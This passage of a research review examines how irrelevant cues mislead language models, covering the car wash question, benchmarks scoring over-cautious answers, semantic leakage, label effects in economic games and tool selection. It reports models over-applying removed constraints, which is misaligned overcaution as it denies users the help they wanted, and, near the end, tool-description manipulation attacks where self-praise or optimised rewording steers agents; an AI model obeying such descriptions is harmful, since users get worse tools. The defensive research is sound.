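In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one part of the question at a time. Contradicting the stated distance changed the score by 3 to 30.3 points, depending on the model, while contradicting the goal changed it by at most 3.5. They calculate that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The upper figure comes from dividing 30.3 by 0.8, so a small change in the goal's effect would change it greatly. The goal did have some effect, since replacing washing the car with a neutral goal moved all six models toward walking, as it should, although four moved by less than one point.

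Another test masked single words in the goal for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Words about washing slightly favoured driving, but "car" and "vehicle" slightly favoured walking. The result for "car" and "vehicle" is the opposite of what one would expect if the model simply associated cars with driving.

The distance sweep is good evidence that distance caused these models' preference for walking, because nothing else in the question changed. It doesn't show how a leading model behaves when it can reason before answering.

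### The 500-prompt benchmark

Li and colleagues then built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to test whether the problem extends beyond car washes. Its 500 prompts combine four kinds of tempting cue with five kinds of unstated constraint. In one, the user wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers. The cue is speed, and the constraint is that one person can't lift the safe.

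Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. Under a strict rule that required all ten answers to be right, scores ranged from 49.6% for Qwen3-32B to 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting each answer separately raised the range to 70.3–86%, so much of the apparent weakness was inconsistency between answers to the same prompt. Models did worst on constraints that require an object to be at the destination, as in the original question, averaging 44.4%. They averaged 71.6% on constraints about what a person or tool can do.

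Scores in HOB did not fall steadily as cues got stronger, as they should if cues pull models toward the wrong answer. Models averaged 59.6% with weak cues, 56.2% with medium ones and 62.8% with strong ones. They scored higher with a small hint about the constraint, 74.5% compared with 59.2% without it. Both results suggest that models often fail because they don't take the constraint into account, whatever the strength of the cue. The distance sweep is evidence against this explanation, but it tested one question on a few open-weight models, and different failures may have different causes.

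The "semantic match" family of HOB prompts comes closer to word association than the car wash question does. The cue in these prompts is a description that sounds related to the goal, such as a gas station for someone with a flat tyre. Gas stations have to do with cars, but many don't repair tyres. The average strict score on these prompts was 59%, almost the same as on prompts with a distance cue (59.1%) and lower than on those with a cost cue (68.1%).

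The scores don't show that matching descriptions are as misleading as short distances. Semantic match prompts involve only one of the five kinds of constraint, because the researchers couldn't find natural examples of the others. The scores therefore partly reflect which constraints were paired with which cues. They also don't show how often the models would have made the same mistake without the matching description.

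A further experiment varied the description in seven steps, from a small convenience store to a full-service gas station with a car care centre. As the wording became more car-related, most models shifted from the mechanic toward the gas station. But a station with a car care centre might be able to fix a tyre, so the facts changed along with the wording. Li and colleagues draw no conclusion from this experiment in the current version of their paper. A cleaner test would state which services the station offers and change only its name.

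### Knowing a constraint and applying it

Some models mention the constraint and still give the wrong answer. In Jo's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a tenth of the failures were of this kind. One answer recommended walking and added that the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with 1,145 requests that can't be carried out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains prices, times or other numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and doesn't produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

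We can't infer much about ordinary use from these rates, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until strong models failed them. The models they used for this included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers, though such requests may have differed in other ways.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising the problem. This figure excludes cases in which the model recognised the problem and refused. Including them lowers it to about 56%, which is still high. The researchers also took requests that four models had recognised as impossible but complied with, and asked the models about them again without the surrounding task. The models nearly always responded correctly. This is expected, since they had already mentioned the problem the first time, but it confirms that they had the relevant knowledge in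 these cases.

### Selectivity

Models may get some answers right through general caution, and HOB's 132 pairs of prompts can help reveal this. The second prompt in each pair removes the constraint. For example, the user may only want to pick up a car wash gift card. Average accuracy fell from 69.2% to 50.9% on these prompts, which look easier, and 12 of the 14 models did worse. This suggests that many of their correct answers came from caution. But the model that graded HOB was least reliable on these prompts, where two human annotators agreed with it 86.8% and 74.7% of the time.

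Li and colleagues therefore built a smaller set, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of questions that human raters had validated. In each pair, one version has a minimal edit that removes the constraint. Models have to pick one of two options, so a simple program can read the answer without a judge. In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times.

For each pair, take the action that the constraint requires, such as driving. Let p(A) be the probability that a model chooses it when the constraint is active, and p(R) the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

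S = p(A) − p(R).

A perfect model has p(A) = 1 and p(R) = 0, so its selectivity is 1. A model whose choices don't depend on the constraint has a selectivity of 0, whichever option it chooses more often.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. It gets the first version right with probability p(A) and the second with probability 1 − p(R), so

balanced accuracy = [p(A) + 1 − p(R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

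For Claude Opus 4.6, p(A) is 1.00 and p(R) is 0.18. Its selectivity is therefore 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is 1.82 / 2, or 0.91. The table gives more exact figures.

| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
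| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Always picks the cautious option | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

A test made up entirely of trick questions measures only p(A). Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on such a test, but so would the imaginary model in the last row, which gives the same answer whatever the question. Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models by p(A) but fourth by balanced accuracy.

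DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters. The raters' score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. The 22 raters were also trained annotators, who may have read the questions more carefully than the 10,000 people in Wunderlich's poll.

When the strongest models make mistakes, they now mostly apply a constraint that no longer holds, which is the opposite of the mistake that made the car wash question famous. Based on its most frequent answer to each version, Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs. In the other 19, it kept the cautious option after the constraint was removed, and it never missed an active constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched correctly in 88 pairs and over-applied the constraint in 12. GPT-5.4 over-applied the constraint in 29 pairs and missed it in eight.

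An over-applied constraint could itself come from word association. The words "car wash" might lead a model to recommend driving even to someone who only wants a gift card. But general caution or having seen the viral question in training would produce the same answer, and CORE-100 can't separate these explanations.

One of the two mistakes is also worse than the other. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. The right answers in CORE-100 are what people would normally prefer, and the less preferred option often still works. A model that isn't sure what the user needs could reasonably lean toward the cautious choice. Balanced accuracy weights both errors equally, so a developer who cares mainly about failed tasks should look at p(A) and p(R) separately.

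GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, and 100% of the time under each of the other four kinds of constraint. On the first kind, Llama 4 Scout scored 28%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. The set has only 16 scenarios of that kind, so the percentages are rough, but in July 2026 at least one widely used model still had the weakness that Kévin's question exposed.

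### Prompts that are supposed to help

The best-known fix comes from Jo, who gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question under six system prompts, with the distance changed to 100 metres. One prompt used STAR, a method for preparing interview answers by describing the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| System prompt | Correct first answers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Expert adviser role | 0 |
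| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 |

STAR raised the success rate from 0% to 85%, much more than the facts about the car did. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it recommends an action. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. This fits Jo's explanation but doesn't prove it, because whatever made the model think of the car could have produced both the task description and the right answer.

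The experiment used one model and one question, and the correct answer was always to drive. Jo didn't include a version in which the user should walk, so the experiment can't rule out that STAR made the model more inclined to recommend driving in general.

The improvement also depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line STAR prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs of a follow-up check. When Jo put the same STAR instructions inside a commercial interview coach's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

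Jo blames instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", that encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps and noted that the car had to be at the car wash. It ended by recommending driving, but an agent that had already acted on the first line would have walked.

This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways. It included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time. The follow-up also didn't include a test of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it isn't clear how much STAR contributed to the model's perfect score.

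Wu and colleagues found that models caught more impossible requests when prompted to check whether a request was feasible. But every request they tested was impossible, so the test could not have detected whether the same prompts also made models object to sensible requests.

Li and colleagues had a similar early success. On HOB, telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 88% and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3% to 79.3%. On CORE-100, they checked whether such prompts made models more selective or only more cautious. They registered the analysis in advance and tested three prompts on four models, for 12 comparisons. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into the steps and resources it requires.

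Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement after correction for the number of tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that drop wasn't reliable after the correction. Listing the conditions had seemed to help GPT-5.4 on HOB. Here it barely changed the model's accuracy when the constraint was active, and it made the model choose the cautious option 4.9 percentage points more often when the constraint was removed.

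A fourth prompt, outside the 12 comparisons, had a much larger effect. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint, and did no better when there was one. This damage would not have shown up on a test made up only of trick questions.

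These results don't rule out every prompting fix. Li and colleagues tried one wording of each prompt, and Opus 4.6 couldn't improve on the constrained questions because it already got them all right. Stating the constraint in the question itself did help the weaker models, though a user who knew to state it would rarely need the model's advice. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy with an active constraint rose from 80.4% to 96.7%, while an added clause that didn't state the constraint left it at about 80%.

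### A judge with the wrong answer key

Researchers often use a language model to grade free-form answers, with a rubric that describes the correct answer. Li and colleagues tested this method on paired questions by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 that the simple program had already scored, 120 from each of four versions of the questions.

The first rubric gave the judge the constraint from the original scenario even for questions altered to remove it. Of the 120 answers to these altered questions, 96 were correct, but the judge marked 95 of the 96 wrong. Under a second rubric, without the assumption that the constraint applied, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 answers.

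The rubric was mainly at fault, since the judge followed the description it was given. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because with the first rubric the judge still agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other three versions. A researcher who checked the judge only on questions with an active constraint would have found no errors, and would then have concluded from the altered questions that nearly every model over-applies constraints.

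## Unrelated words that change a model's answers and choices

The misleading cue in the car wash question was related to the trip, but a word can also influence a model when it has no bearing on the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it completed the sentence with "school bus driver", though liking yellow has almost nothing to do with a person's job.

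A word can affect a model's answer even through a meaning that the speaker didn't intend. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking and stayed home the next day because of an injury, GPT-4o said she had hurt her ankle.

### Measuring leakage

One odd answer proves little, since GPT-4o might call some people school bus drivers anyway. Gonen and colleagues therefore wrote 109 test prompts and matched each with a control prompt that left out the unrelated word. The control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was simply "His favorite food is". They then compared how close in meaning each output was to the word, here "koalas", and scored every pair:

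- 1 if the test output was closer to the word than the control output was
- 0 if the control output was closer
- 0.5 if they were equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and it should be about 50% if the word has no effect. A model that leaked on half of the prompts and ignored the word on the rest would score about 75%, so the Leak-Rate is not the share of answers that leaked.

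All 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama family, scored well above 50%. With BERTScore, one of three automatic measures of similarity, the rates ranged from 66.8% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o scored 76.9%. GPT-4's rate was 61.2% on one measure and 84.4% on another, so models are comparable only on the same measure.

Llama models leaked more after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests:

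| Model | Leak-Rate before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

Only the difference for Llama 2 13B could easily be chance. Developers usually build agents on instruction-tuned models, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. Instruction tuning may teach models to treat everything in a prompt as something the user wants them to use, but the experiment didn't test this. These models are long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

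### Smaller and newer models

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested whether smaller models leak less because they have learned fewer associations. It compared four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their leakage rates, measured with BERTScore, were 69 to 83% on the original prompts and 61 to 77% on 720 new prompts about colours. The smallest model had the lowest rate in three of four comparisons, but the 3-billion-parameter model usually leaked more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

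The high score partly reflects repetition. After a sentence about tangerine orange icing, the 3-billion-parameter model made the candles tangerine orange too. The first sentence seems to have had little effect on the smallest model's output, so its low score isn't a sign of better judgement. In one example, it put a tree in the yard whatever colour the house was.

The best evidence for models from 2026 comes from *Can You Keep a Secret?* by Holtzman and West (2026). They gave each model one of 15 words, such as "violin" or "invoice", and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories prompted by different words and picked the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

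When the prompt said only "Your word is" and gave the word, the reader chose correctly 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five main models and 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. But a person who heard this before writing a story might well take the word as the theme. In another version, Holtzman and West told the models that the word was secret and not to mention it or hint at it. The reader was still right 70 to 80% of the time for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

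GPT-5.4 did much better, with the reader right only 42% of the time. Holtzman and West still count this as leakage because it is reliably below chance. The evidence for leakage is weak because the 420 comparisons per model reuse stories about only 15 words. Opus and DeepSeek were right 43% and 50% of the time when they read GPT-5.4's stories.

Leakage also depended on the task. There was none in short jokes, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 showed clear leakage. An unrelated word apparently has the most influence when many different outputs would be equally good.

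Larger models leaked more in this test too. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while the reader was right 84% of the time for stories by a 70-billion-parameter model. However, if the small models also read their own stories, as in the main experiment, they may have missed the clues.

### Leakage or a reasonable guess?

Someone who hears "He likes koalas" just before a question about his favourite food may suppose that the speaker mentioned koalas for a reason. If the model is making the same assumption, it is doing what people do in conversation, and "undue influence" is the wrong description. The control prompts in the original study show that the extra sentence changed the output, but this would also happen if the model had sensibly taken the sentence as a hint, so they don't rule out this explanation.

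Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, went further by attaching the word to somebody else. They wrote 246 prompts with an unrelated concept, each in three versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Same person, pronoun | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
| Same person, name | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| Different person | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

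If models leaked only because they were building a profile of one person, the Leak-Rate in the last version should have been close to 50%. It stayed well above that for all nine models, and four leaked more when the people differed than when they matched. Profile-building therefore can't be the whole explanation. The leakage could still come entirely from models treating the detail as a hint, because a reader might wonder why anyone would mention Henry's koalas at all.

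Two other results are harder to explain that way. Nobody who understands "cold feet" would take it as a hint about an ankle, though the evidence from idioms is mostly a few printed examples. In the secret-word experiment, the word shaped several models' stories even though the instructions made clear that it should not.

Chen and colleagues also connected leakage to gender bias. They used 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and asked for the likely gender of an unnamed person. In the direct version, the person shopped at the store. In the indirect version, the person only walked past it, and the control for this version was a person walking down the street.

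For concepts associated with women, the indirect version raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, merely encountering something, such as by walking past it, had 73% of the effect of being involved with it. The usual tests of gender bias attach the stereotype to the person in question, so they would miss this effect.

The control mentions no store, so it can't rule out that any store would have had the same effect. A measurement on four base models, which are models without instruction tuning, suggests that it would not. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop multiplied the odds of a female word by roughly 1.1 to 1.3, while concepts associated with women multiplied them by about 2.3 to 2.8.

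The study covers short English prompts, and eight of its nine models have at most 8 billion parameters. The ninth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025. In a long conversation, other information might outweigh a single stray word, or the effects of many stray words might add up.

### The same game with different labels

When a model writes a story or names a favourite food, there is no right answer, so an unrelated word can change its choice without making the answer worse. An agent, however, chooses among a few actions that have consequences. Researchers can study such choices with economic games, because they can change the words while keeping every payoff the same.

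In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

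Words affect people in this game too. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a paper on how language affects choices, recounts a 2004 experiment in which people cooperated more when the researchers called the game the "Community game" instead of the "Wall Street game". The name may tell players what to expect from each other, so responding to it needn't be a mistake.

The clearest recent experiment on models is in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026). Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered without reasoning first. The researchers changed the prompt in stages. They removed a sentence stating the equilibrium, then replaced the game's name with a neutral description, then doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Finally, they renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect"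 to "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No stated equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

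Removing the game's name made no difference to the three larger models, but changing the labels lowered their cooperation by 42 to 64 percentage points. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, nearly always defected until the familiar name and description were gone.

These figures are rough because each relabelled result comes from three to five runs, and the runs differed widely. When Qwen2.5-72B always took its most probable answer instead of sampling, it still cooperated in every round with the new labels. The fall in cooperation is most convincing for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

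The experiment shows that the labels changed the models' moves, but not that they made the moves worse. Two players who cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 points each, and two who defect earn 50 each. The word "Cooperate" may also have worked as a signal between the two copies, much like the title "Community game".

When the larger models played against Llama-3-8B, which defects, they soon defected too, even though their options still included "Cooperate". The label seems to have determined their choices only while the opponent's behaviour gave them no reason to choose otherwise.

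Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a word-triggered process inside the models, "rather than missing competence", keeps them from playing the equilibrium. Their results show that familiar labels steered the models, but give less support to the claim that the models were otherwise competent. Without those labels, the larger models played a noisy mixture of moves instead of consistently defecting. On 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none.

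With the original wording, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it reasoned step by step before answering, and the two Qwen models also defected much more often. The researchers didn't test reasoning with the new labels, so the experiment can't show how much the labels would matter to a model that reasons. All four models also date from 2024, which makes the results weak evidence about current agents.

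### Changing the whole story

Other studies reword the entire game, which covers more situations but makes it harder to attribute an effect to a particular word. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested 40 versions of each of seven economic games, all with the same payoffs as the original game. The researchers fitted a simple rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some wordings, then compared it with a rule fitted to another wording. The discrepancy averaged 0.349 for four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be near zero if wording didn't matter, though it doesn't measure the share of choices that changed.

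The discrepancy was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.53 for games about sharing money or trusting a partner. Stories about sharing and trust may suggest norms of fairness, so some of the difference could come from the same kind of inference that people make.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average discrepancy from 0.373 to 0.326. It cut it by 80% in games with an explicit payoff table but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored between 0.05 and 0.13, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on the three games in which the other models were steadiest.

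*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports a larger effect. Across three models and four games, cooperation was 31 percentage points higher with a story about sharing with friends than with one about business. The paper reconstructed this figure from rates that others had published, without running the games again, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Order, letters and errors in the analysis

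Even neutral labels can bias a model toward one option. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a bias toward the letter A that persisted when the researchers switched the order of the actions. Order can also matter by itself. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 fairly small open-weight models and found that reversing the order of the same two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, as large an effect as renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect". Experimenters who change a label also need to vary the order, or they may mistake a preference for the first option for a response to the word.

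In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, favouring a name was useful. Groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of ten names by matching each other in pairs. Five models matched from the first interaction by always choosing the first name on the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these models still converged on the same name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. That name was no better than the others, but a shared preference helps when agents need to agree.

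Mistakes in the analysis can make a framing effect appear where there is none. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) traced one apparent collapse under a new framing to a zero that the analysis software had silently inserted. The benchmark's software had also recorded default values as choices when it couldn't read a model's answer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not try swapping the two labels, as in the calendar example, so it is unknown whether their models would still choose "Cooperate" if it named the defector's move.

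## Choosing a tool by its name or description

The labels in those games were single words, but an agent sees a name, a description and a list of arguments for each of its tools. As Faghih, Wang and colleagues explain in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), the usual ways of connecting tools to a language model, including the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP), show the model nothing else about them. The model doesn't see a tool's code, and the developer can write anything in the description.

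When two tools do different things, an agent's preference for one may mean that it has understood the documentation. When the tools do the same job, no choice is wrong, so a consistent preference must come from the wording, the order of the list or the model's familiarity with a particular tool.

Tool order alone can have a large effect. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of the same tool, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 76.7% and zero. The copies' names differed only in a final 1 or 2, so the numbers may have contributed. Sneh, Yan and colleagues found in *ToolTweak* (2025) that models can use identical tools at very different rates when the tools' names end in these numbers, perhaps because the models treat the numbers as a ranking.

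### Five services for the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five web services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or turning an address into coordinates. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that all five services could satisfy. Each model handled every request five times, and the researchers rotated the list so that each service came first once.

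They measured bias by comparing a model's choices with an even split. If P_i is the share of choices that went to service i, and there are K services, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|.

δ is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one service got 60% of the choices and the other four got 10% each, δ would be ½ (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. A model that always chose the same service would score 0.8, the maximum for five services. The same formula applied to positions in the list measures a preference for certain positions, such as the first.

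| Model | Bias toward particular services | Bias toward list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two scores, which gives 0.25 to 0.38. Even a model that always picked the same service would average only 0.4, because the rotation would spread its choices evenly over the positions. A model that always picked the first service on the list would also average 0.4. Most of the models were therefore close to following a fixed rule of this kind.

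Position mattered most in groups where no service stood out. In other groups, such as the one for addresses and coordinates, every model mostly chose one service. All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA tended to favour the same services, which suggests they were responding to something in the text or had learned similar preferences in training.

The services in a group were not perfect substitutes. GPT-4 and the researchers checked that all five could do the task, but the services had different parameters, and a model may reasonably prefer one that is easier to call. Faghih and colleagues avoided this problem by using two copies of one tool.

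To test the effect of familiarity, Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-detection service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which was still less than an even share. The training text repeated both the name and the description, so the experiment can't show which of them the model had learned to favour.

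One remedy uses a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list the tools that can handle the request, and ordinary software then picks one of them at random. This lowered the average bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice divides work fairly among equally good services, but it can't correct a mistake by the smaller model, which reads the same names and descriptions as the agent.

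### Scrambling names and descriptions

Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the text of the tools, only with Gemini and GPT-3.5, to find out which part mattered. For each change, they measured how far a model's choices moved from its original ones, using the same kind of distance as before.

Replacing both tool and parameter descriptions with random text moved Gemini's choices by 0.450. Scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group moved them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved them by 0.338. Changing only the names, either by replacing them with random strings or by shuffling them within a group, had smaller and less consistent effects. Scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive overall, but changing descriptions still had the largest effect.

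The effects differed greatly between groups. Swapping two services' descriptions also swapped their popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another.

The models still favored particular services after the meaning was removed from the text. Gemini's bias rose to about 0.42 when the descriptions were scrambled, and it stayed about as high when the names were also replaced with random strings. Blankenstein and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to learned preferences that people can't readily interpret. Some of it may also have come from the parameter fields, since the models could still see some of them.

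They also looked for features that predict a service's popularity and report that the best predictor is how similar the description is in meaning to the request. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3 235B and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance with 50 services. None of their seven features measured how closely the request resembled the service's name, so this analysis can't be used to compare the influence of names and descriptions, and the scrambling experiments are better evidence for that comparison.

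### One sentence of self-praise

Faghih and colleagues changed only the description between the two copies of a tool. They used 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of whether models write correct tool calls, and ran each request with the tools in both orders. The table shows the ratio of a model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original.

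| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It should be called whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| It is the most effective function for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Both of these in one sentence | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| It is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| It is trusted by OpenAI | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The combined version kept the sentence praising the tool and added a longer description, a usage example, and claims about users and maintenance. With this version, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%.

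Reasoning before answering didn't stop a tool's description from swaying o4-mini, the only reasoning model among the ten that Faghih and colleagues tested. It correctly used the tool with the self-praising sentence in 87.2% of cases and the tool with the original description in none. Combining that sentence with other edits gave the tool only a small lead (45.4% to 37.8%), so adding more praise doesn't always help.

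This is strong evidence that descriptions steer choices, since the tools' functions were the same and the researchers controlled for order. It is weaker evidence of word association, because "should be called whenever possible" is an instruction that the model may have obeyed. The claim to be the most effective function is the only information the model has about quality. Believing it does no harm when both tools work, and the models' accuracy hardly changed in these tests. Believing it would do harm in a real market, where the provider of a slow or expensive tool could make the same claim.

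### Rewording as an attack

A dishonest provider can go further and use a program to search for persuasive wording. Sneh and colleagues tested a program that repeatedly rewrites a tool's name and description and keeps the version that agents choose most often. Each tool competed with four others that did the same job, so an even split would give it 20%. The average selection rate rose from about 20% to 81% for a DeepSeek model, the least resistant of the six models, and to 34% for Llama 3.1, the most resistant. These figures use the best of up to ten versions of each tool, so luck may account for a small part of the gain.

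One defence is to have a model paraphrase every description in neutral language before the agent reads it. This cut the rate for DeepSeek from 81.6% to 48.6%, but for GPT-OSS-20B only from 73.6% to 63.3%. Paraphrasing worked much better against a fixed sentence of praise like the one Faghih and colleagues used, cutting the rate for Grok 3 Mini from 89.4% to 22.7%. The defence doesn't change tool names, so the agent still sees a boastful name. That may be one reason it worked less well against the program, although some persuasive claims in the descriptions probably survived too.

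Sneh and colleagues also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Their abstract lists it among the defences that reduce bias, but their experiment provides little evidence for this. The perplexities of manipulated and ordinary descriptions overlapped almost completely, so no simple cut-off could separate them. Manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, so a filter that also considered length might do better.

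### Renamed tools and similar names

In all these experiments, every tool on offer could do the job. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested choices where only one tool was correct. They took about 1,000 requests from BFCL and another public collection, Seal-Tools. Each request came with at most ten tools, and the researchers changed the text of the correct one in several ways.

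For a request to send an email, the correct tool was `send_email`, with the description "Send an email to a recipient". The versions were:

- a new name, `msg_dispatch`, with the same description
- the old name with a reworded description, about pushing a notification to a mailbox via the SMTP protocol
- new argument names, such as `target_addr` instead of `recipient`
- new wording for the name, the description and the arguments together
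- the original tool alongside additional ones with similar names, `send_email_template` and `email_draft_manager`

The table gives error rates in percent. In most columns, an error means the model called the wrong tool or one that wasn't on the list. The two columns marked with an asterisk also count calls to the right tool with wrong arguments, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

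| Model | Original | Reworded description | New tool name | Similar names added | New argument names* | All three changed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7 | 31.5 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.4 | 29.3 | 47.5 | 36.0 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
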